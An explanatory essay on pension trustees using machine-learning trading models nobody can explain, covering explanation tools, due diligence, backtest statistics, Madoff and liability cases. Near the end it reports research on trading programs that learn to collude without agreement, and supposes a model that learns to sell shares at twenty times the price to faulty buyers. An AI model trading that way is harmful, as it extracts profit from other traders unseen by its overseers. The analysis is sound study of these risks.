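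The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, but the views are their own. They warn that explanations can misrepresent a model, change drastically after small changes to the data, or be wrong but plausible. There is also no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They caution that, for language models, an appealing explanation may not represent the model's internal reasoning.

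Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation tools instead of one. This would help when different people need different explanations, but less so when the tools disagree about a single trade. Averaging their results would not solve that problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that averaging two conflicting rankings gives a third that is "not the consensus of anything".

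They also propose an exception for models that fall somewhat short on explainability but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. A firm using the exception would need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions.

This is a sensible compromise for a bank that predicts which borrowers will repay, because it soon has thousands of outcomes to learn from. Pellworth would find it hard to qualify, since even five years of unseen data could not rule out that its trees' advantage was luck.

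The 2025 report from CFA Institute is more optimistic. Its summary states that SHAP and LIME isolate "exactly which input variables influenced" a prediction. That is too strong, given how often the two tools disagree. But it acknowledges that there is no standard measure of an explanation's quality, and that people tend to trust explanations without examining them. A portfolio manager who would have questioned a strange purchase may approve it because it comes with a neat chart.

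One alternative the report considers is "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the decision to a person. For the shoemaker, this might mean presenting the case that investors have overlooked its growth alongside the case that the growth came from one large order. Few people could weigh such evidence for fifty shares every month, but they could do so for the largest or strangest trades.

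Investment professionals evidently consider the problem unsolved. In 2024, lack of explainability was the second most common barrier to adopting AI that they named, according to CFA Institute research cited in InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable*.

### Would a simpler model do?

A firm can avoid most of these difficulties by using a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so SHAP adds nothing. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for such models, and *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* cites her view that explanations added afterwards amount to fitting a story to the outcome. Around 2018 the asset manager BlackRock shelved work on some neural-network models of liquidity risk because they were hard to interpret, according to *Quants ‘running into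 walls’ with AI interpretability*.

The objection that simple models are less accurate may not hold for predicting the American stock market as a whole. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the "virtue of complexity" that AQR's Bryan Kelly and his co-authors had claimed. They built models with up to 12,000 inputs and found that none beat a forecast equal to the average past return. Models trained on real economic data had no statistically significant advantage over models trained on randomly resampled data with no predictive content.

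Choosing among shares is a different task, because thousands of companies provide far more data than one market. AQR reports its large gains from complex models in this task. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) provides some independent support for searching widely, although the resulting model can be much smaller than the search. As the number of candidate predictors grew into the millions, models that selected a limited number of them eventually earned higher Sharpe ratios on unseen data than models that used them all.

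A model can also be complex in one part and simple in another. The model in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* first uses a neural network to estimate nine measures of what analysts think of a company, such as changes in their earnings forecasts. It then uses a linear formula to predict the company's return from those nine numbers. On unseen data for American shares, it explained 10.5% of the variation in annual returns, compared with 7.6% for a standard neural network.

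In that test, interpretability improved accuracy. But the first stage is still a black box, and its nine estimates explained only about 24% of the variation in analysts' actual views. A number labelled "earnings forecast" may therefore measure something else, and a manager who relied on the label could give clients the wrong reason.

In the validator's test, Pellworth's trees beat the linear model by 0.06% a month after trading costs, which would be worth about $4.3 million a year on $600 million. But the trees' returns are so uncertain that Pellworth can't tell whether the simpler model would cost its clients $4.3 million a year or nothing.

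A simple model may still have no reason behind it. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) quotes a former Renaissance employee who described the firm's most important statistical tool as "simple regression with one target and one independent variable". A regression like that is easy to follow, yet Renaissance still could not explain many of its signals.

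## How can investors check a manager whose model they cannot see?

Pellworth can run explanation tools on its own trees, but the nurse's trustees have neither the code nor the data. They have to rely on what Pellworth tells them, what other firms can confirm, and the strategy's results. Investors call this checking due diligence, and it continues for as long as they stay invested. They assess whether the strategy is likely to make money and, in operational due diligence, whether the firm is honest and competently run.

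### Questionnaires and interviews

The trustees' consultant would normally begin with a questionnaire. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds, first published its version in 1997, and Wood (2024), in *Act now! Your input matters*, calls it the industry-standard template. The latest edition adds more than 100 questions and revises those on performance, outsourcing and technology risk (AIMA, 2025). Managers that trade on models, like Pellworth, also fill in a separate module (AIMA, *models and systematic trading*).

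Some investors now ask about AI as well. AIMA surveyed only 18 institutional investors for *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* (2025), and 29% of them, or about five, already had specific questions about generative AI in their questionnaires. Another 29% expected to add some that year. The questions covered model oversight and explainability, data privacy, intellectual property and compliance. In the same survey, 60% said they would be more likely to invest in a hedge fund that spent a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI.

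The consultant Cambridge Associates looks for the controls it recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026): a formal approval process for new AI tools, human review of their output, and strict limits on the confidential information that staff can enter. One hedge fund the paper describes evaluated every new AI model and signal before using it and kept a record of staff prompts. Another let staff use personal ChatGPT accounts for investment work, with no policy and no logs.

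An investor should want to know which of those two funds it is dealing with. But these controls mostly protect data and catch careless use of chatbots, and Pellworth could adopt all of them without learning anything about why its trees rate the shoemaker highly.

Investors can learn more from an interview. CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain* (2026), a blog post, advises investors to pick one trade from the last quarter and ask why the model made it. A strong answer names the signals behind the trade and gives an economic reason why they should have led to it. In a standard answer, the manager names the signals but struggles to give the reason. The post calls an answer concerning if the manager can't reconstruct the decision and points to overall performance instead.

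An honest answer from Pellworth would fall somewhere between standard and concerning. According to the post, even a concerning answer doesn't make the model wrong. But the question rewards managers who are good at inventing reasons. It works better as a test of whether a manager that claims to understand its trades really does.

A question about a past mistake is harder to answer with a plausible story. According to CFA Institute, questionnaires rarely ask managers to describe a specific failure and what it taught them about the model's assumptions. Pellworth might describe the day its tree model bought a stock because a share split looked like a 50% fall in price, then show the consultant the data check it added afterwards. The consultant can look up the split and when the check was added.

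### Research records and change controls

The consultant can also test Pellworth's records without seeing its code. She names a date last year, and Pellworth loads the trees and data it archived that day and runs them while she watches. The resulting trades should match the broker's records. If they don't, she would want to know whether staff overrode the model, somebody changed it without leaving a record, or the firm doesn't keep proper archives.

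The consultant then asks who can alter a model after its release, and to see the log of changes. In 2019, an honest answer from Two Sigma about who could alter its models would have revealed the weakness that a modeller later exploited. She should also ask how many strategies Pellworth tested before choosing this one, because she can't interpret its track record without that number.

### Custody, accounts and the way out

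Some of the most useful checks don't depend on Pellworth's word. A custodian, usually a bank, holds the shares. An administrator calculates what the fund is worth and sends statements to investors, and an auditor checks the accounts once a year. If all three are independent of Pellworth, it can't invent holdings without deceiving or corrupting several other firms. The consultant should contact each of them directly, using contact details she found herself, since a dishonest manager could forge a letter from any of them.

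Outside administrators have become normal, at least in private investment funds such as private equity. In Cambridge Associates' *2025 Private Investment Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026), 87% of the managers reviewed in 2025 used one, up from 65% in 2018. Cambridge Associates also expects investors to need their own checks more as the SEC carries out fewer examinations.

A separate account gives the trustees more control than a fund does. The scheme's own custodian holds the shares in the scheme's name, and Pellworth has only the authority to trade them. The trustees can see every position, so they can check for themselves that Pellworth keeps to the 30% cap on small companies. They can also notice problems that no limit covers. For example, AXA Rosenberg's clients complained about their exposure to certain industries before the firm told them about its coding error.

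Managers may refuse to give each client a separate account, because running many small accounts is expensive and a client who sees every trade could copy the trades or pass them on. As a compromise, the administrator can check the limits every day and report only breaches, or an outside risk firm can receive the positions and send the trustees a summary by industry, country and company size.

The trustees should also settle how they can withdraw their money. Suppose Pellworth's fund allows withdrawals at the end of each quarter with 60 days' notice, and limits each investor to 25% of its original stake at a time. If the trustees decide to leave on 10 February, they have missed the March deadline, so they get their first payment at the end of June and their last at the end of the following March, more than a year later. If their money were in a separate account, they could stop Pellworth from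 trading it the same day.

Exit terms matter more for an unexplained strategy because trustees can't expect early warning of a problem, so they need to be able to withdraw quickly when they learn of one.

### What a track record proves

None of these checks shows whether the strategy makes money. For that, the trustees have Pellworth's returns. If the returns are independent from one period to the next and the strategy doesn't change, then

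t = Sharpe ratio × √years

and a t-statistic above 1.96 is the usual standard for ruling out luck. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (1.96 / 0.5)², or about 15.4 years, to reach it. At a ratio of 1 it needs 3.8 years, and at 3 only about five months. These are the times at which a strategy performing exactly at its true level would pass. A slightly unlucky one would take longer.

So trustees can tell quickly that a fund is good if it trades very profitably, but with an ordinary good fund this may take longer than most trustees serve. The formula also assumes that the trustees are looking at a single strategy chosen in advance, which is almost never the case.

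Suppose Pellworth tests 100 strategies that are all worthless, each over one year. Their true Sharpe ratios are zero, but the measured ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best will look excellent. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out the standard approximation for how good it will look on average:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

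N is the number of independent trials and σ is the standard deviation of their measured Sharpe ratios. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With 100 trials and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over one year | Over five years |
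|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A longer test helps because σ shrinks with the square root of time. Even then, the backtest with the best result can mislead investors even if every backtest was run honestly.

### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this search. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced it in 2014, after other researchers had spent more than two decades on the problem, as *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) recounts. It compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with SR₀ instead of with zero:

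DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) ]

Here T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period (per day, for example), not per year. The denominator makes the test harder to pass for a strategy with occasional large losses. The result, between 0 and 1, is roughly the confidence that the strategy is better than the luckiest of N worthless ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

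Suppose Pellworth's backtest covers five years and has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Its t-statistic is 1.5 × √5, or 3.35, which would look conclusive if this were the only strategy Pellworth had tried. If the returns are normally distributed and Pellworth tried 10 strategies, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.96, which just passes. With the same returns, it falls to 0.79 if Pellworth tried 100 strategies and 0.54 if it tried 1,000, in which case the trustees have learned almost nothing from the backtest.

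Only Pellworth could know how many strategies it tried, and its researchers may not remember. For this reason, *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes N from a ledger of every strategy its system evaluated rather than from anyone's estimate. The trustees could ask for such a ledger, which needn't reveal what the strategies were. If Pellworth never kept one, the trustees should assume it tried many.

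Counting trials isn't quite straightforward even with a ledger, because a hundred versions of the same idea with slightly different settings amount to far fewer than a hundred independent trials. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups similar trials into clusters and counts the clusters. That is reasonable, but a manager who wants a better score can lower the count by choosing broader clusters.

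The correction for the number of trials is often severe. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola against each other. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, so luck could easily explain its performance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* evaluated its strategies on 139 days of data after logging 545 trials. A strategy would have needed a daily Sharpe ratio above 0.26, or about 4.1 a year, to match the best result expected from 545 worthless strategies.

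Investors can check a manager's reported performance by redoing the calculation. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 on about three years of Chinese share data, after trying roughly 50 configurations. It gives a threshold Sharpe ratio of 0.93 and a 0.978 probability that the true ratio exceeds it (the deflated Sharpe ratio). That comfortably passes the usual standard of 0.95, but putting the paper's own numbers into the formula gives about 0.88, which fails.

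A live record is better evidence than a backtest because Pellworth can't redo last year's trades. However, the trustees' choice of manager can also introduce selection bias. If their consultant follows 100 managers and introduces the one with the best year, the trustees face the same problem, even if every manager tried only one strategy. Standard Signal's advertised Sharpe ratio above 3 calls for the same caution, since people hear about the start-ups that did well. The trustees can avoid much of this bias by writing down which managers interest them and counting only later returns.

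### Changing markets and rare crashes

The test would have two weaknesses even with a perfect count of trials. One is that it averages over the whole record. Suppose Pellworth had a Sharpe ratio of 1 for eight years, until rivals found the same patterns, and a ratio of zero for the next two. Its ten-year ratio would be about 0.8, with a t-statistic of 2.5, so it would pass easily even though the strategy had stopped working. The early returns also came from older versions of the trees.

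The other weakness is that a record can't include a crash that hasn't happened yet. Imagine a fund that usually earns 0.6% a month above the risk-free rate, with monthly volatility of 1%, but has a 1% chance each month of losing 60%. On average, it earns slightly less than the risk-free rate. But it has a 55% chance of going five years without a crash, and its record would then show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 and a t-statistic of 4.6. The deflated Sharpe ratio wouldn't reveal this risk, because its adjustment for large losses uses only the losses in the data.

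A client who sees the positions might spot a fund with this pattern of returns, because such funds often sell insurance against market falls. An investor who understands a strategy can often guess that it will produce this pattern. When the strategy is unexplained, the trustees need limits on borrowing and on selling options, the usual ways to build such a fund.

### Madoff's proprietary strategy

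Bernard Madoff's record would have passed every statistical test above. Madoff ran a respected New York brokerage and secretly managed money on the side. He claimed to buy a few dozen large American shares and use index options to limit both gains and losses. Fairfield Sentry, the largest fund that passed money to him, reported returns of about 10.6% a year for nearly 18 years with volatility of about 2.5%, according to *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009) by Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle. Its Sharpe ratio was about 2.5, which over that period gives a t-statistic above 10.

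When Barron's magazine asked Madoff about his method in 2001, he called it "a proprietary strategy". Clients who knew that real quantitative managers also kept their methods secret had little reason to find this odd. But Madoff had made up his returns, and in December 2008, when client statements showed about $65 billion, he confessed that he had been paying old clients with new clients' money.

Ordinary operational checks would have exposed Madoff. His own firm acted as manager, broker and custodian, so nobody independent held the shares. A call to the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of American share ownership, would have been enough. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that on one day in January 2005, Madoff's records showed about $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies for three clients, while the depository's records showed about $18 million.

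Madoff's auditor was another warning. The consultant Aksia told its clients not to invest after finding that the auditor had one active accountant, who worked in a 13-by-18-foot office. Anyone could also compare Madoff's claimed trades with the market and see that the exchange had too few index options to support a strategy of that size.

Staff at Renaissance Technologies, which had an indirect stake in Madoff's fund, checked some of his figures in 2003 and couldn't make them add up. They reduced the investment but did not report him, according to the SEC's inspector general. Renaissance was willing to trade on signals it couldn't explain, but it could check that its own trades had happened.

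Madoff could have given a sensible reason for any of his trades at the interview, because his staff made them up using past prices. An investor who relied mainly on how well a manager explains trades would have preferred him to Pellworth. The trustees can tolerate some secrecy about how a model works, but they should refuse to invest if a manager won't let anyone confirm that the assets exist.

### May a pension trustee choose a strategy nobody can explain?

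The trustees also have duties, because they invest money that belongs to people like the nurse. If she works for a private American hospital, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) probably covers her pension. It requires trustees to act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters, so courts hold them to the standard of someone who knows about investing. A federal appeals court held in *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983) that "a pure heart and an empty head are not enough", so trustees who lack that knowledge have to get help.

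Courts judge trustees mainly on how they investigated an investment, not on how it turned out, a standard lawyers call procedural prudence. Trustees who investigated properly and then lost money have usually met it. Trustees must also keep monitoring their investments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015).

ERISA doesn't forbid any type of investment for being complex. The Department of Labor, which enforces much of it, took the view in 1979 that no investment is prudent or imprudent merely because of how risky it is. In a 1996 letter on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset, the Department wrote that trustees should have enough expertise and information to understand the risks and potential returns, and where appropriate should see simulations of how the investment would behave in abnormal markets.

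Pellworth could supply that kind of information without giving a reason for any trade. The letter was about derivatives, so it applies to an unexplained model only by analogy, but the risks it describes are similar.

ERISA can also restore some of the protection that investors lose when the fund is the manager's client. If pension plans and similar investors hold 25% or more of any class of a fund's shares, the fund's manager generally owes ERISA duties to those plans directly.

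British pension trustees are in a similar position under different rules. The Pensions Act 1995 lets them delegate investment decisions to an authorised manager. They are not responsible for the manager's mistakes if they took all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it has the right knowledge and experience and is doing the work competently. Regulations require trustees to aim for the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the whole portfolio. The Pensions Act 2004 also requires them to know and understand the principles of investing pension money.

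A manager that doesn't know why it trades can still show that it is competent through its testing, controls and results. Trustees who had looked only at the results would find it harder to show that they had checked the manager properly.

So a trustee can probably choose an unexplained strategy under either system, provided the reasons are written down and would convince an expert. The size of the investment also matters. If a $500 million scheme puts 2% into Pellworth and the trees repeat the 31% loss from the worst year of their backtest, the scheme loses about 0.6% of its assets. Trustees would find it very hard to defend putting half the scheme into the trees, because they could not say what would make the strategy fail.

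A weakness of procedural prudence is that trustees can assemble an impressive file after they have made up their minds, and there is some evidence that they do.

### What due diligence finds, and what investors do with it

For its *Operational Due Diligence Practices Survey* (2024), the Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), which sets voluntary standards for the industry, asked 44 institutional investors how they check managers' operations. Of these, 77% carried out a full review before hiring a new manager, and 60% said they visited in person. But 41% did not always have enough time to complete a review. Just under a quarter had felt pressure to approve a manager despite the risks they had found, and another one in seven preferred not to say whether they had.

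Among investors with a dedicated team, 32% gave it a formal veto. Of those with a veto, 73% used it rarely or at most once a year. That could mean bad managers drop out early, or that the people with the veto don't feel free to use it. Some respondents complained that colleagues had overlooked the risks they identified because the decision to invest had already been made.

Due diligence reviews do find problems. *Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012) examined 444 due diligence reports on hedge funds. In 21% of cases, managers had misrepresented past legal or regulatory problems, and in 28% they had made incorrect or unverifiable statements about something else. A risk score based on the reports helped predict which funds would later fail. However, investors typically commissioned the reports after a fund had done well and attracted money, when they were probably least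 inclined to walk away.

These figures suggest that a questionnaire is worth sending mainly because somebody can check the answers. A consultant who files Pellworth's replies without contacting the administrator or searching court records misses most of the questionnaire's value.

Investors may also misjudge a model because it is a model. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people predicted students' test scores and could use a statistical model that made imperfect forecasts. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did when they could adjust each forecast slightly. If clients react the same way, a manager can win them over by promising that a person may override the model, whether or not the overrides improve returns.

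Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people make an estimate, see some advice, and revise it. On average they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The results may differ because Dietvorst's participants knew the model made mistakes, and a fund's clients will certainly see its model make mistakes too.

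In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2023), Germann and Merkle tested whether investors avoid algorithms. Participants could tie their pay to a human fund manager or an algorithm, and showed no strong preference for either. They followed past returns and could not separate skill from luck. Confusing luck with skill is probably the more expensive mistake for the nurse's trustees.

Institutions might still be warier than students. *Man vs. Machine* (2017), by Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, reported that model-driven funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the assets. Between 1996 and 2014, these funds performed about as well as funds run by human judgement, after adjusting for risk. The paper suggested that algorithm aversion might explain why some large investors avoid them. Its writers had ties to Man Group, which sells model-driven funds and so has an interest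 in that explanation. The gap between 31% and 26% is also small, and an investor could reasonably prefer a manager who can explain a loss.

### Investors too small to ask

Investors need bargaining power to do almost any of this. A $20 million scheme that wants to put 2% into Pellworth would be investing $400,000. A proper review costing $20,000 would use up 5% of that before the first trade. Pellworth wouldn't open a separate account for that amount, and might not answer extra questions. The nurse, with a few thousand dollars of her own savings, can do even less.

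Small investors may rely on larger ones, such as big pension funds, to have checked the manager. Madoff's clients relied on each other in this way, and on funds that charged them fees for due diligence. Some were also reassured because the SEC had examined him. Sharing the cost of checks works only if somebody does them, so a small investor would do better to pay for part of a consultant's report and read it.

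American mutual funds already have several of the structural checks. The law requires proper custody and an annual audit, limits borrowing, and lets investors leave on any business day. Funds also publish their holdings. If Pellworth ran a mutual fund, the nurse would automatically get most of what the trustees had to negotiate for. Her financial adviser, if she has one, could use AIMA's due diligence checklist for advisers to retail investors, which covers the manager's experience, governance and risk management.

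She still couldn't find out how many strategies Pellworth tried before it found this one, or who can change the trees. A fund's board could ask on her behalf, though Aegon's case showed that a manager may not tell the board the truth. Regulators could require funds to publish the number of backtests behind any simulated record they advertise. This would take little extra work if firms already kept a ledger.

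The objection is therefore largely right about hedge funds and less so about mutual funds. Small investors can protect themselves at no extra cost by buying a cheap index fund instead, though they would give up whatever advantage Pellworth's trees have, if any.

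## Who answers for the loss when no person made the decision?

The trustees can't sue Pellworth's model, so if the strategy loses their money, they have to show that a person or a firm did something wrong. Pellworth might answer that the model generated the trades and nobody could have predicted them. Few courts have considered that argument. An English dispute over an AI-run account came close to trial, and a Singapore case produced a long judgment on whose knowledge counts when two computers make a contract.

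### The K1 account

In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for the company VWM. The account was to trade only on signals from the K1 supercomputer, an AI system that supposedly used live news and social media to predict the mood of the markets. VWM wanted no human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019). Tyndaris said K1 had been tested extensively, both on past data and live.

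K1 started trading in December 2017. VWM's notional investment, which set the size of the trades, peaked at $2.5 billion. VWM lost about $22 million, $20 million of it on 14 February 2018, and demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris claimed about $3 million in unpaid fees and eventually sued. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

For its misrepresentation claim, VWM had to show that Tyndaris had told it something false and that it had relied on the statement, but it didn't have to explain K1's trades. Samathur Li, the investor behind VWM, alleged that Tyndaris's chief executive had grossly misrepresented K1 while marketing it to him, according to the NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?*. Even if no person decided to make the trades of 14 February, a person had sold the client on K1. A client who keeps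 the sales presentation may therefore be better placed to sue than one who has only the record of trades.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager and how much human intervention was appropriate. The second point was awkward for VWM because it had asked for no intervention, though a client who asks for that hasn't thereby agreed to a badly tested system.

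The trial was due in mid-2020, but the parties appear to have settled first, so no court ruled on these questions. Simmons & Simmons also considered whether a manager could argue that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the manager's conduct and the loss, and thought the argument unlikely to persuade a court in the short term. That seems right, because a manager who sells clients the use of a model that makes its own decisions can hardly treat one of those decisions as an outside event.

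### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed most of the standing orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that generated those orders. Over the next six days the orders dwindled. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

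A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each when the going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken buyer would accept an offer at such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake. They also considered anything that he or whoever was running the program learned before the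 trades.

Boonen could explain why he chose 10. His program needed a starting price for its calculations, even when there were no other orders to copy. He had first used a very high number, then 50, then 10. He knew the program might place orders at that price but thought it unlikely that anyone would accept them, and he didn't know about Quoine's fault. Four of the five judges found that he had neither known of a mistake nor acted improperly, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

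The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he thought it obvious that such a trader would have seen a serious error. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human trader reviewing a deal when both sides had chosen to let programs make it.

### What the trees "knew"

The majority limited their test to deterministic programs, which they described as always producing the same output from the same input and doing only what their programmer told them to do. Boonen's software met both conditions, but Pellworth's trees meet only the first. Until Pellworth retrains them, the same data about the shoemaker will always produce a forecast of 0.40%, but no programmer chose the thresholds that produce it. Simmons & Simmons suggest that a court might reach a different result for a non-deterministic system.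 But the harder problem with a learned rule, whether or not it behaves predictably, is that it has no programmer who, like Boonen, decided what it would do.

Suppose Pellworth uses a second model to place its orders on an exchange with no price limits. From past trades, this model learns to offer shares at twenty times the market price whenever there are no other sellers, because faulty programs occasionally accept. Pellworth's programmer can truthfully testify that she never considered this possibility. Under the majority's test, Pellworth would probably keep the money, and it would have a better defence than a firm whose programmer had considered it.

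The judgment limits this advantage. If someone at Pellworth reads the trading log, sees forty such sales and leaves the model running, Pellworth knows what it is doing. The court also treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. But a firm that simply failed to check is in a stronger position than one that checked, which gives the owner of a model nobody understands a bad incentive not to check it.

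Mance's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone at Pellworth thought. But traders need to know that their deals will stand, and his approach makes that less certain because prices in a real crash can also look absurd. The majority's approach is reasonable for programs like Boonen's, but Mance's looks better for learned rules.

### The contract decides most claims

Quoine also lost because of its own user agreement, which described a filled order as "irreversible". In a risk statement on its website, Quoine claimed a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that no term of the contract gave it that right.

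In asset management, the contract often settles a claim before anyone discusses the model. Many contracts make the manager liable only for fraud, deliberate breach and gross negligence. English judges have said that gross negligence includes serious disregard of an obvious risk. Suppose Pellworth doesn't check its price data, the trees mistake a share split for a collapse in the price, and the trustees lose $1 million. A careful manager would have caught the error, so Pellworth was negligent, but the trustees would probably recover nothing under such a contract. They would have a much better case if an analyst had warned about share splits twice and her boss had ignored her.

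A contract may also cap how much the trustees can recover. If they invested $10 million at an annual fee of 0.5% and the cap is one year's fees, they can recover at most $50,000 of their $1 million loss.

A gross negligence standard is especially generous to the manager when a strategy is unexplained, because few of the strategy's risks are obvious until they have caused a loss. The trustees would do better to negotiate promises that don't depend on fault. If Pellworth promises never to hold more than 30% in small companies, and the exclusions don't cover that promise, the trustees need only prove that it held, say, 45% and how much the excess cost them.

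American law restricts clauses that purport to limit an adviser's liability. The Investment Advisers Act voids any term that makes a client waive compliance with the Act. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC also warned that these "hedge clauses" may mislead clients into thinking they have given up rights they still have. The SEC sees few if any circumstances in which such a clause would be acceptable for a retail client, while for an institutional client it depends on the facts. ERISA goes further and voids terms that relieve a plan's fiduciary of responsibility.

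A right that clients can't waive may be worth little to them. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors, Inc. v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful contract and get back what they paid under it, but can't use it to sue for damages. The trustees could therefore recover their $50,000 in fees, but not the $1 million. For the rest, they would need a claim under ERISA or under state law, where the exclusions matter most.

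### Collusion without an agreement

Some conduct is unlawful only if someone had a particular intent or made an agreement. American futures law bans spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. The main American ban on collusion applies only if competitors made an agreement. A model could learn to do something very similar without anyone intending or agreeing to it. European and British market abuse rules cover such conduct more easily because they define manipulation partly by its effect, such as giving other traders a false signal about demand.

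The best-known research on the problem is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). They simulated a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, others trade at random, and the price responds to the total of everyone's orders. They then replaced the informed traders with learning programs that could not communicate.

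Such traders can make more by holding back, as an invented example shows. Two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000, the price rises by $8 and each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, each makes $6 a share, or $18,000. But each is tempted to cheat, because a trader who goes back to 4,000 while the other stays at 3,000 makes $20,000 and leaves the other with $15,000.

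The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from an action a (here, the size of an order) in a situation s, and updates the entry after every trade:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profits. The formula doesn't refer to rivals, yet the programs ended up earning more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identified two reasons.

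In markets with little random trading to hide what each program was doing, the programs learned to all trade heavily for a while whenever the price suggested that one of them had traded too much. This made it unprofitable for any program to trade too much.

In noisier markets, the programs colluded because they all learned badly in the same way. Suppose a program has learned that an order for 4,000 shares earns $20,000 and an order for 3,000 earns $18,000. Random trading then makes a 4,000-share order lose $30,000. With α at 0.1, and ignoring future profits, the program's estimate for the larger order falls to 0.9 × 20,000 − 0.1 × 30,000, or $15,000. It now chooses the smaller order, and once it stops experimenting, it never tries the larger one again to correct the estimate. Profits on large orders vary more, so programs abandon them more often. If every trader has this bias, they all place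 smaller orders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because there was no agreement. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and an American prosecutor would also struggle to prove collusion without an agreement. But other traders pay for the extra profit whatever it is called. A better reason for caution is that the programs learned in a stable simulated market with few competitors, while real markets change and a rival who trades more aggressively can enter.

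If Pellworth's model learned to hold back in this way, the trustees would have no complaint, because they would share the profit. The people who lost would have no contract with Pellworth, so the duty it owes its clients would not help them. Regulators are worried about a related problem, in which many systems react alike and worsen a market fall. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's financial stability committee examined in November 2026 what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information.

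### Three ways to assign the loss

Under strict liability, Pellworth would pay for the harm its model causes even if it had been careful. The trustees would not have to prove a fault inside software they can't see. But investing involves losses even when everything works. If the model lost 10% of a $600 million portfolio, Pellworth would owe twenty times its annual fee of $3 million, so it would in effect be insuring the portfolio against market falls. Limiting the rule to malfunctions would help, but it is often unclear what counts as a malfunction in a strategy nobody can explain. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, extend strict liability to software, but they cover injury, property damage and loss of data, not pure investment losses.

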